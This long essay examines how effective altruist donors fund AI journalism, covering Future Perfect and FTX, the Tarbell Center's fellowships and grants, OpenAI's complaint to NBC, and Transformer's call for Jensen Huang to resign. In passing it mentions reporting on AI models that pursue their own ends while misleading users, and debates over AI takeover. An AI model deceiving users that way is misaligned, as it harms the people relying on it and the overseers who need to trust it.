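This shows that Matthews would insult a donor's business in print while the donor was paying. It doesn't settle the argument about the profile, because the passage comes from a different article. In the same passage, he also wrote that Bankman-Fried could do a lot of good with the money FTX produced. One would expect a writer who believed in the philanthropy to praise it even while criticizing the crypto business. Matthews had been writing about earning to give since 2013, nine years before the grant. Belief therefore explains his admiration better than the $200,000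 does, although the grant could still have made editors more comfortable with that admiration.

Future Perfect's coverage became much harsher after FTX failed. That November, Bankman-Fried exchanged Twitter messages with Piper, who published them. When she asked whether his talk of ethics was "mostly a front", he agreed that a lot of it was. The interview was damaging, but by then he had no money left to give, so it is weaker evidence of Future Perfect's independence than a similar story in August would have been.

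In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), which again disclosed the grant, Matthews examined the movement's share of the blame. He faulted a culture that was "deeply immature and myopic" rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. He wanted the movement to copy older philanthropic institutions, take fewer risks and build stronger guardrails. He also wrote that the movement had saved lives and that this was no time to give up on it.

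Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* dismissed the article as "really just an arrogant defense of EA". The philosopher Richard Chappell, himself part of the movement, replied in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* that some of its criticisms were right and important but that it drew the wrong lesson. Defector has a point, because Matthews never seriously considered whether the movement's basic ideas were at fault. But he told the movement's members that they had enabled a man accused of fraud, and they had reason to listen to him because he was one of them.

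Vox put the project on hold. It had spent $14,000 of the grant and said it would give the remaining $186,000 to a restitution fund if somebody created one, according to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got From Disgraced FTX*.

### What it has published on AI

By October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Future Perfect had run long explainers on why AI might endanger humanity, along with shorter news pieces about progress in the field. Piper told her audience that this publicity could backfire if readers concluded that the only danger was careless technology companies, which regulation could fix. She thought that any group building advanced AI, including a government or a nonprofit, would face very hard technical problems. Many journalists consider how their articles might affect politics as well as whether they are accurate, as Piper did here, but few discuss those effects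 with a movement that has a position on the outcome.

Philanthropic funding probably lowered AI's share of Future Perfect's coverage in its early years. The Rockefeller grant freed it from the page-view targets that many other Vox departments had. Piper said that without grants it would have moved towards AI and plant-based meat, which readers liked, and published fewer of the articles that did badly. Her pieces on global health rarely reached beyond about 10,000 loyal readers.

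In an August 2022 article, Matthews wrote that he had dropped his scepticism of 2015 and now thought AI safety was an urgent problem. But he had much less faith that anyone knew how to solve it, and he had not begun giving money to AI causes. He also questioned Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, writing that "we just don't know" whether it made AI safer or only sped up the race.

On 17 May 2024, Future Perfect published its most damaging story about an AI company, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). It revealed that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, and shares often made up most of an employee's pay.

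Sam Altman replied the next day. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should never have existed and that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later Piper published a second story based on leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' shares at risk.

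OpenAI then promised to release former employees from the agreements and not to cancel vested shares, according to *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong discussion that cites Bloomberg. One participant noted that nobody had confirmed that every former employee got the message, and that anyone still bound by an agreement could not say so.

This was good reporting. Piper relied on documents and caught OpenAI's chief executive in an apparent falsehood, and the company changed its policy. Any technology reporter would have wanted the story. Piper's background may well have helped her get it, because several of the people leaving OpenAI were safety researchers who had lost trust in its leaders, and she had been writing about their concerns for years. But the story hurt Anthropic's main rival, so it is weak evidence of how Future Perfect treats Anthropic, in which the section's own donor had invested.

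### The Argument

Piper later joined The Argument, a liberal magazine that Jerusalem Demsas, formerly of The Atlantic, launched in August 2025. It had raised about $4 million from investors including Arnold Ventures and Open Philanthropy, as well as a grant from Emergent Ventures, according to Newser's *Lefties Launch Their Argument*. Open Philanthropy contributed $1 million, for subjects other than AI. The magazine focuses mainly on housing, public transport and more efficient government, but it also publishes articles about AI.

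In 2019 Piper thought that taking money directly from Open Philanthropy could make readers doubt Future Perfect's independence. Six years later she joined The Argument, which took Open Philanthropy's money. The cases differ somewhat, since The Argument had several backers and Open Philanthropy was not paying for work on AI. But a small magazine has one budget, so a million dollars for housing coverage frees other money to spend on AI. Its writers also know who the backers are, whatever the money is for.

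Newser describes Open Philanthropy as an investor, which would give it a different kind of influence from a donor's. If it bought shares on the same terms as everyone else, its $1 million would have bought about 5% of the company, which the fundraising valued at $20 million. A shareholder that small can't give orders. It can decline to invest again, but it can't threaten to withhold next year's grant as a donor can. No published account shows Open Philanthropy trying to influence an article. The early criticism of the magazine was about politics. In *A Losing “Argument”*, published in The Nation, Silverman (2025) complained that the magazine repeated the mistakes of an old alliance between neoliberals and Washington journalists.

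### For and against writers who believe

Writers who share the movement's views often cover a subject early. Future Perfect ran its piece on epidemics more than a year before Covid, and it was explaining AI risk when most newsrooms saw it as science fiction. Matthews described how this happens. Before he found effective altruism, he was covering Congress, and everyone he met was having the same few arguments. At the movement's gatherings, he met people working on ultraviolet light that might kill viruses, on food for survivors of a nuclear war and on whether insects are conscious. A reporter who goes to such events for years learns who knows what and which claims the experts privately doubt.

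The same habits narrow a writer's view. If Piper found her stories on the movement's forum, she would tend to hear about the problems its members had already noticed. A reporter who spent as much time with AI ethics researchers or warehouse workers would find different stories about AI, which might be just as important. This bias is very hard to detect, because each published article can be accurate and fair while other stories go unwritten because nobody thought of them.

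Affection for the movement is also a problem. In August 2022 Matthews admitted finding it hard to write dispassionately about a movement that had "profoundly changed" his life. He recalled asking conference organisers to pay for his flight, as journalists invited to speak usually do. When they said they were short of cash, he felt ashamed because the money should go to bednets, though nobody had pressured him. According to YesPress' *Dylan Matthews*, an unsigned online profile and thus weak evidence, he left Vox in December 2025 and now manages a fund that pays for the kind of work he used to cover.

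FTX is the best evidence against relying on journalists who share the movement's views. Future Perfect's writers knew Bankman-Fried's ideas and his circle better than almost any other journalists, and they still missed the biggest story about him. CoinDesk, a crypto trade publication, published the leaked balance sheet that set off the collapse. Its reporters were also specialists, but in his business rather than the philanthropy that Future Perfect's writers knew about.

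Writers who share the movement's views are well suited to explaining a technical argument about AI or winning the trust of a worried researcher. An editor might want someone else to investigate the movement's donors and organisations, because that is where these writers are most likely to give people the benefit of the doubt. A reporter who thinks talk of extinction is marketing has the opposite bias and could easily ignore a safety researcher with a real story.

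## The Tarbell Center and OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms, including those of Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and NBC News, whereas Future Perfect's donors support a section of one website. In October 2026 the centre also announced its first large grants to newsrooms. Nearly nine-tenths of its recorded income comes from Coefficient Giving, so it gives effective altruist donors a more direct part in funding news about AI than any other programme does. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC News about a story by one of the centre's fellows.

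### From a forum post to a journalism centre

The centre, which started as a fellowship, is named after Ida Tarbell, whose reporting on Standard Oil in the early 1900s helped to break up the company. In September 2022, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* (Crosson and Training for Good, 2022) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to spend a year covering "important topics such as global poverty and existential risks". Cillian Crosson had co-founded Training for Good, a careers organisation that came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator with close ties to the movement. Fellows would get up to $50,000, advice from experienced journalists and a fortnight in Oxford, and would mostly work remotely. The organisers expected them to take an "impact-focused perspective" into major newsrooms afterwards.

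That first advertisement did not single out AI. A year later, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Crosson, 2023) invited applications only from people interested in covering AI, and offered them nine months at a major newsroom and a study group on how AI works and how governments might control it. ChatGPT had come out between the two advertisements, so editors now had their own reasons to want AI reporters.

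The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. By September 2025 the centre also gave small grants for individual stories, paid senior writers to spend months on AI, and published the newsletter Transformer. One of the senior writers, Nathaniel Popper, had covered technology for The New York Times. He spent six months researching AI and then became an editor at Bloomberg. The centre expanded its goals faster than its staff, which numbered 12 in October 2026. It first hoped to support 1,000 good stories by 2029, then raised the target to 10,000 by 2030.

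The centre explained its purpose to donors in *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising appeal on the Manifund website. Some of its aims are common in investigative journalism, such as exposing corporate lobbying and checking whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Others come from the AI safety community. The appeal lists journalists' scepticism about the dangers of AI as an obstacle to good coverage, and says this scepticism is mainly because few of them have looked closely at the evidence. It says every major newsroom should have a team that understands the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI, and that AI deserves at least as much urgency as climate change.

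Timnit Gebru, who has looked at the evidence for years and remains a sceptic, would presumably disagree that reporters are too sceptical. An organisation that tells donors this has taken a side on an open question, even if it never tells reporters what to write.

A Tarbell employee recruiting colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the centre "is not an advocacy org", that it often funds reporting its own staff disagree with, and that anyone who gets frustrated by enforced neutrality shouldn't work there. The employee had come from effective altruism and was still looking for a middle ground between its culture and journalism's. Crosson's senior colleagues come from both backgrounds. Leah Harrison, who handles newsroom partnerships, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg, and Sawyer Bernath, who runs operations, used to direct the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

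### How the fellowship works

Applications for the 2027–28 class closed on 22 November 2026. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applicants take a work test in December or January and then interview with the centre. Those who pass talk to newsrooms in February and March, and the centre names the fellows in late March. An editor can therefore turn down a candidate, but can only consider people the centre has already approved.

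Training starts in June. The centre calls it a three-month programme, though the timetable is nine weeks of full-time remote study and, after a short break, a week together in August. Fellows then work as reporters from September to May, with the chance of a second year. The host newsrooms are in seven cities, including London, Washington and Hong Kong. The centre's partners now include NPR, CBS News, USA Today, CNBC and Fortune.

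Pay for Tarbell fellows has risen quickly. i79 Media's *2026 Tarbell Fellowship for journalists interested in artificial intelligence* lists $60,000 to $80,000 for the 2026 class and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows. The next class will get $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living, and senior fellows will get up to $135,000. Senior fellows now need at least seven years of experience, up from five. The programme is no longer only a way into journalism for beginners, because established reporters can now apply without expecting a beginner's wage.

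The host newsroom's editors assign and edit the fellows' work, Tani was told by people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, who would not discuss them on the record. The Verge, a Vox Media site, treats its fellows much like junior employees. Even the conservative Washington Examiner, which has attacked the programme twice, accepts that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everything else their hosts publish.

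This is a stronger protection than a promise from a donor, since an editor at Bloomberg does not work for the centre and has a reputation to protect. But the centre chooses, trains and pays the fellows, and it has paid for some to stay a second year. Fellows who want that extra year have a reason to please the centre, though those who want a permanent job have more reason to please their editor. By the centre's own count, 42% of former full-time fellows had found journalism jobs at leading outlets by September 2025. Others were freelancing, had extended their placements or had left journalism.

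### What the training teaches

The course covers the basics of AI and of journalism, with set reading, guest lectures and marked assignments. The summit adds workshops and more speakers. Earlier calls for applicants promised feedback from experienced journalists and the chance to meet leading AI reporters.

Much of what an AI reporter needs to learn is uncontroversial, such as how companies train a model, what a benchmark measures and how to read a technical paper. But a course could present a disputed subject like AI takeover as an established danger, one hypothesis among several, or marketing, and a beginner would find it hard to tell which was a fair summary of the field. The choice of speakers and readings therefore matters. An outsider judging the training would want to know whether fellows hear from AI ethics researchers like Deborah Raji and engineers who think the fear of AI takeover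 is overblown, as well as from the safety organisations that share the centre's donors.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has been a source for several fellows. In comments on the Manifund appeal, he wrote that they often asked better questions than their senior colleagues, had actually read the paper and made far fewer factual errors. He added that he did not mean "they represent my opinion". But Hobbhahn works in a field funded by the same donors, and he wrote those comments while recommending a $10,000 donation to the centre. A fellow who interviewed him about Apollo would have been interviewing someone who helped to finance the fellow's own programme.

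### Who gets in

The centre's website says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That is probably sincere, but its recruiting could still tilt the results. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the ideal applicant as someone thinking deeply about "transformative artificial intelligence", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The post also says that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which most editors would call advocacy.

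Luke Kemp's warning about unconscious selection by funders applies here. Even a good reporter who thinks transformative AI is a fantasy is unlikely to apply, and may do badly in an interview about its implications. But the centre advertises to journalists with no connection to the movement, and host newsrooms have little reason to accept a candidate who sounds like a campaigner.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the donors' worries about AI, also doubted that the programme was needed in a November 2025 review. He wrote that he never ran short of technology reporting to read and was not sure that people who wanted to do this work needed fellowships. He still thought the centre was worth funding because journalism in general needed to be better.

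### The money, by donor

Manifund also keeps a public database of AI safety grants. Its entry on the centre, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists 17 grants from 11 donors between 2022 and 2026, totalling $25,993,457.

| Donor | Amount | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 5 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 3 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 1 | 2% |
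| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1 | under 1% |
| Seven individuals | $39,193 | 7 | under 1% |

The total includes $28,650 that the centre later returned. In September 2026 it gave back everything it had raised through its Manifund appeal, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud. The amount returned equals the sum of six donations that the database still counts, including Hobbhahn's.

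Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several donors missing from Manifund's table, including Scott Alexander's ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, so the table's total is too low. The listing doesn't include the amounts they gave, but Coefficient's share would hardly change unless one of them gave millions.

Other sources may give a much smaller figure for the centre's funding. Open Philanthropy published a grant of $575,000 for the fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* has a later version of the same entry, which lists $999,000 and has a note that the funder updated it in February 2025. Part of the gap arises because this grant went to Training for Good, the fellowship's first home, and also paid some of that organisation's running costs, so a search for grants to the Tarbell Center could miss it. Most of the rest comes from when the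 grants were counted. If the $999,000 is one of the five Coefficient grants in the database, the other four average about $5.5 million, and a count made before the largest of them would have been far lower. Some figures are also published only as ranges, such as the gift from the Future of Life Institute, which the centre reported as between $100,000 and $1 million.

The grant page also lists the grant under "growing and empowering the community" of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, the same purpose for which Open Philanthropy funded training courses and career grants. The donor evidently expected that more reporters who understood AI would help its cause, though the label does not mean that fellows had to join the community or write on its behalf. The label does support critics who call the fellowship part of a movement-building effort.

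As far as the records show, the centre depends on Coefficient much more than Horizon depended on Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Without Coefficient it would have received about $2.9 million in five years, which might have paid for a small fellowship. It has tried to attract other donors, and one of its supporters, Marcus Abramovitch, criticised it for this. He was "not a fan of trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone but Open Philanthropy. But because the centre supplies newsrooms with reporters, having more donors would be worth the effort, since it could then do without any one of them. His complaint is sensible for most charities, because fundraising takes time and one donor's dollar buys as much as another's.

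### OpenAI's complaint

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode, a small nonprofit, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose more about safety. On 10 October, Calvin accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken the bill while legislators were still debating it, with its lawsuit against Elon Musk as a pretext (Fortune, *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law*, 10 October 2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were a routine attempt to establish facts for the Musk case (Krietzberg, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, 2025).

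NBC News ran its own story that month, reporting that OpenAI had taken legal action against several nonprofits that criticised it. One of the organisations in the story was the Future of Life Institute. Musk was an early donor to the institute, so OpenAI had at least some reason to ask it about him. The NBC reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the institute was one of the Tarbell Center's donors.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC, pointing out that the centre paid the reporter and that the institute helped fund the centre. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story. The dispute became public in December, when Tani reported it. He wrote that OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the story, not by the reporting itself. OpenAI declined to comment to him.

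OpenAI was right about the disclosure. If a reporter on a fellowship partly paid for by a hospital chain wrote that an insurer was bullying hospitals, readers would expect to be told about the fellowship. That NBC later added the note suggests its editors agreed. NBC should have included it from the start, since it needed only one sentence and would have left OpenAI only the story itself to object to.

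The complaint is much weaker as a reason to doubt what NBC reported. OpenAI knew which subpoenas it had sent and to whom, so it could easily have pointed out an error, but there is no published account of it doing so. Fortune (now a partner of the centre) and the news site Puck also covered the subpoenas, which suggests that NBC would have had reason to run the story whoever paid the reporter. Donor influence could have affected the story's emphasis or how much space OpenAI got to reply, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

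The institute's 2024 grant was also small, at less than 1% of what the centre has received since 2022. Its share was higher when the story came out, because some of the other grants came later. The centre has a larger tie to the institute through Tallinn, who co-founded the institute and has given the centre fourteen times as much as the institute has. Readers would have needed to know about him too to judge how close the centre was to the organisations in the story.

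Crosson, the centre's executive director, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separated its funding from its fellows' work, and that the centre never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". He found it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". He had a point, but the second half of his answer does not address the disclosure, because an accurate story can still leave out something readers should know about its author.

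Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, replied that the organisation had no part in coverage decisions and had every reason to believe that the centre and its partner newsrooms kept to proper editorial standards. She described Coefficient Giving's concern about AI's risks as "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Bajekal, who now speaks for the centre's main donor, used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. There is nothing improper in that, and a grant-maker that wants to talk to editors would naturally hire one.

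An executive at another outlet that had worked with the centre told Tani that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". OpenAI is also in a poor position to object to outside money in newsrooms in general, since it has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026).

### Free labour for one ideology?

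Accelerationists and their allies complain more broadly that news organisations are accepting free labour and that the result favours one ideology. The claim about free labour is largely true. NBC News took on its fellow, an AI reporter paid by someone else, in September 2025 and announced heavy layoffs the following month.

A newsroom with a free AI reporter, like a Senate office with a free biosecurity expert, will probably do more on that person's subject than it otherwise would, and no one is offering it free reporters for other subjects, such as the courts. The centre tells its donors that it wants more coverage of AI. Whether that helps one ideology depends on the content of the stories, since a fellow who reported that AI was overhyped would also add to the coverage.

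In late 2025, the Washington Examiner tried to show that the stories lean one way. Its report, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, reviewed articles by that year's fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples include chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, students cheating, leaks of personal data, bigoted models and data centres' electricity use.

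These examples fit the headline badly. Most of the topics belong to AI ethics or ordinary consumer reporting and have little to do with human extinction. Only one, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is a typical worry of the community that effective altruist donors built. If the donors wanted to buy coverage of their own concerns, they got little of it. The Examiner might answer that donors who want AI regulated gain from any bad news about it. That is possible, but by this standard nearly all critical reporting on the industry would count as evidence of their influence.

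The review also gave no numbers and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have written about the same things. The Examiner acknowledged that some fellows had written positive pieces but objected that "these same authors often pen negative pieces as well", though a reporter who writes both seems to be doing the job properly. The Examiner's example was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient and, a few days later, that chatbots' flattery might harm people's mental health.

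Its account of the funding was mostly accurate. It named the main donors correctly and quoted the centre's denials, but it wrongly described Moskovitz as running Open Philanthropy, when he was its main funder.

Tani's judgement was more careful than the Examiner's. He thought fellows had produced interesting work and "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some favourable to AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But with public trust in the media at a record low, he thought editors might want to "think twice" before accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view on such an important subject. He saw the fellowships as one of many ways news companies had relaxed old boundaries for money. Another is taking a cut when readers buy products they recommend.

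Semafor, where Tani is media editor, also took a Tarbell fellow in early or mid-2025, and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this in his article but did not say why the arrangement ended. Editors may have had doubts about the funding, or the fellow may not have suited the newsroom. A host can end a placement when it chooses, and it loses little by giving up a reporter it was not paying for.

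Whether his advice is sound depends on what would happen if editors said no. A large, well-funded newspaper could hire its own AI reporter and avoid the problem. A smaller outlet might have no AI reporter, so its readers would get more of their AI news from company announcements. For that outlet, a trained fellow and a clear disclosure may well be the better choice.

### Anthropic's "allies"

The Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) on 17 September 2026, during the Trump camp's attacks on effective altruism. The article described organisations that warn about AI as backed by Anthropic's allies. In 2025 the Examiner had called the Tarbell Center's backers tech donors who were sceptical of AI.

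The centre's two largest donors have a history with Anthropic, since Tallinn and Coefficient's main funder, Moskovitz, both invested early. The word "allies" suggests that the donors also pay for alarming stories to help the company. The NBC story would fit that theory, since it embarrassed Anthropic's main rival, but the scoops critical of Anthropic that Tani mentions do not. The donor at the centre of OpenAI's complaint does not fit it either, because Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed November's statement that Anthropic is not safe. The label was more useful politically in September 2026 than it would have been a year earlier, because Dario Amodei had become a target.

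### The $10 million pledge and the grants to NPR

Less than three weeks after Crozier's article, the centre announced that it would give $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported on 4 October in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. A year earlier, it had planned a $500,000 trial of such grants. The first two awards alone came to $730,000.

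The larger grant, $480,000, went to "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video programme about technology by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, former presenters of the New York Times podcast "Hard Fork". NPR (2026) had announced its partnership with them on 16 September. According to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, the other grant, $250,000, went to NPR's Power and Influence team to expand its coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power.

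"Machine Gods" is an unusual choice for the centre, which had concentrated on text and long-established news organisations. The employee recruiting on the forum had said that the centre did not focus on podcasts or video and that people who wanted to make TikToks should work elsewhere. The grant gives the centre a share in a programme that has two famous presenters and carries a national broadcaster's name. NPR needed new income because Congress had withdrawn federal funding for public broadcasting in 2025.

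*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the centre's funding priorities, which include investigations of the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy in America, Britain and the European Union, reports of AI incidents, China, and AI's effect on jobs. They also include the technology's "transformative potential", which could include positive coverage. Newsrooms make all editorial decisions. Applications for the current round close on 11 December.

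A grant for a team can make a newsroom more dependent on the centre than a fellowship does. When a fellow leaves, the newsroom loses one reporter it never paid for. If the centre stops funding a team, the newsroom may have to lay off its own staff, so its managers have more reason to care what the centre thinks of them. The centre's smaller grants for single stories carry much less of this risk because the money ends with the story. These grants now go up to $20,000, according to SEJ's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a notice for environmental journalists.

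NPR's Power and Influence team is also likely to have reason to report on the centre's donors. Money in AI politics comes from the companies and their investors, but also from people who want the companies restrained, and Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders on that side. A reporter on the team who investigated Coefficient would be investigating the source of most of the centre's recorded income, and therefore probably of much of the team's grant. The firewall allows such a story, but an NPR editor would still have to assign it knowing who might be asked to renew the $250,000 grant.

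## Two disputes of November 2026: Transformer on Nvidia's chief and a New York Times hire

The Tarbell Center also publishes the AI newsletter Transformer. On 9 November 2026 Transformer's editor called for the resignation of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on. Nine days later The New York Times ran an essay about Anthropic's employees by Jasmine Sun, a writer it had just hired. Sun had received money that year from an Anthropic shareholder and from the Tarbell Center. At the end of the month the right-wing financial site ZeroHedge connected the two articles in a story about Anthropic's investors and the press. But Transformer and Sun had different main funders, and Sun's was not effective altruist.

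### Who runs Transformer

Shakeel Hashim, the former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, edits Transformer, which covers the AI companies, their lobbying and the laws that might restrain them. In *The unseen acceleration*, Hashim (2025) wrote that Transformer had grown that year from a one-person newsletter to a newsroom of three, and that it was written for "decision-makers". Transformer discloses on its ethics page that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

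Transformer's writers have less protection from donors than the Tarbell Center's fellows, who answer to editors at other organisations. The center publishes Transformer, and the same grant-maker is the main funder of both, so no outside editor oversees Transformer's articles. Readers have to trust the people in charge to keep fundraising separate from editing.

Some of Transformer's articles include their own disclosures. In *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, an article about an AI bill, Hashim noted in brackets that his publisher received funding from the Future of Life Institute. The newsletter has also published contributors with opposing views on regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, defended an AI safety bill he had sponsored, while Jess Miers and Ray Yeh argued that making AI companies liable for their chatbots' effects on mental health could leave users worse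 off.

### Why Hashim wanted Huang to go

In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at a Singaporean company called Megaspeed. Anonymous sources in American intelligence believed she was spying for China, which denied it. Wilkins (2026), in *As Multiple Affairs Emerge, Calls Grow for Jensen Huang to Resign*, cautioned that the spying claim was unproven and that such sources had exaggerated stories about Chinese spies before. Jensen Huang then admitted to an affair, but this did not settle whether she was a spy. On 8 November Nvidia's board promised an investigation and said it had confidence in him.

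The next day, Hashim (2026) argued in *Jensen Huang should resign* that the board did not need to wait for its findings. He relied mainly on two points that would hold "even if Alice Huang is an ordinary civilian".

The first was a conflict of interest. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer that had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of the company's hardware, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia's code of conduct requires employees with a conflict to withdraw immediately from any decision it affects. Nobody outside the company knew whether Huang had told the board about the relationship or kept out of decisions about Megaspeed. Hashim thought Huang should resign if he had not.

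Hashim's other main point was that Huang had misled people. On 29 October Huang had told Bloomberg that his dealings with Alice Huang concerned Megaspeed and were "all completely normal and not unusual". An Nvidia spokesman had said much the same to The New York Times. Nvidia's shares fell when the truth came out. The fall suggested that investors thought the matter important, and it could lead to lawsuits.

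Hashim turned to China only after this. Nvidia had repeatedly opposed American limits on exporting advanced chips, and officials suspected Alice Huang of encouraging that position on Beijing's behalf. They also suspected Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China. Hashim presented the idea that a spy had manipulated Jensen Huang as the worst case, not an established fact. He thought the board might keep Jensen Huang anyway, because there was no clear successor and the company had a lot of money at stake.

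Huang resigned three days later as president, chief executive and a member of the board, according to Nvidia. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) attributed his departure to the revelations about his affairs. A petition to reinstate him passed 150,000 signatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*, and some employees complained that the company had not properly explained why he left. The board reappointed him on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned.

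### Was Transformer campaigning?

Within a day or so, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) retold ZeroHedge's story in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026). The headline connected Anthropic's investors with both Sun's hiring and the call for Huang to resign, implying that a newsletter funded by an Anthropic investor had campaigned against the head of another company.

Hashim was campaigning in the sense that any editor who calls for a resignation is, and he did it openly, in an article whose headline stated his opinion. The best evidence on whether his funding played a part is what other people wrote that week. The Economist published a leading article headed "Jensen Huang must resign" on 11 November. Larry Kudlow, a Fox Business host and former economic adviser to Donald Trump who is hardly part of an effective altruist network, also wanted Huang to go, as did members of Congress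 from both parties.

Transformer made the call two days before The Economist did, so Hashim was not simply following larger publications. But the facts he used were already public, mostly from reporting by the Financial Times, The New York Times and Bloomberg. Congress and the financial press were also demanding that Nvidia's chief go, so a newsletter with a tiny staff is unlikely to have forced the departure.

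Not every commentator agreed with them. Stratechery, a widely read newsletter on the technology business, called governance a bigger risk to Huang than national security. That was close to Hashim's reasoning, but Stratechery hoped Huang would keep his job. An editor could accept all of Hashim's facts and still think Nvidia was better off keeping him.

The theory that Hashim was helping Anthropic financially makes little sense. Anthropic is an Nvidia customer, and Huang's resignation shook the whole AI industry a week before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, when it needed investors to feel confident about AI. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main funders, had also moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit the year before.

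Transformer has also criticised Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Hashim asked why Amodei's policy proposals were "so timid" if he really believed that extreme danger was close. He thought the mismatch made Amodei easy to dismiss as "just another tech CEO crying wolf". The article is good evidence that Transformer does not work for Anthropic, but no evidence that it is independent of its donors' views, because a funder worried about AI catastrophe might well agree that Amodei did not go far enough.

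A more plausible suspicion concerns export controls. Many effective altruists want to keep advanced chips out of China, and Huang was the best-known opponent of those limits. Transformer had explained a proposal to make American chipmakers serve domestic customers first, and before the scandal it had run a piece called *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. Four days after he resigned, the American government restricted renting American chips to Chinese companies. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) describes this change as one of several developments that followed from his departure. People who wanted tighter controls therefore had a reason to be pleased when he left.

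Hashim might have been slower to demand a resignation if Huang had supported the controls, but the same suspicion would apply to any editor with views on China. Such a bias would come from his beliefs, and he could have had it without a grant. No evidence has appeared that anyone at Coefficient or the Tarbell Center asked for the article or saw it before publication.

Hashim did not mention Coefficient in the editorial, so a reader who arrived from a link on social media would have had to find the ethics page to learn about the funding. The omission matters less than NBC's did, since Coefficient was not part of the story. But he had disclosed a similar tie in brackets when he wrote about Ted Cruz's bill, and doing the same here would have made ZeroHedge's later story less of a revelation.

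### Jasmine Sun's essay and who had paid her

Sun was a product manager at the newsletter company Substack until 2025. She now writes what she calls an "anthropology of disruption" about AI and Silicon Valley culture. She had already reported for the Times on AI's effects on work when it announced on 17 November that she would join its Opinion section to write a weekly newsletter about AI and help with editorials on technology.

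Her essay on Anthropic appeared the next day, 18 November, when the company priced its shares and a day before the public could trade them. Some accounts leave the order unclear, but Patience wrote in a newsletter that morning that Anthropic would set its price "later today" and start trading on Thursday the 19th.

After a year of talking to Anthropic employees, Sun described their beliefs about AI safety and asked whether the company could keep to its safety mission once it had public shareholders. Someone trying to help sell the shares probably wouldn't have asked that question that day. But an essay can raise doubts about a company and still leave readers thinking well of its employees, so the doubts don't settle whether readers should have known about her funding.

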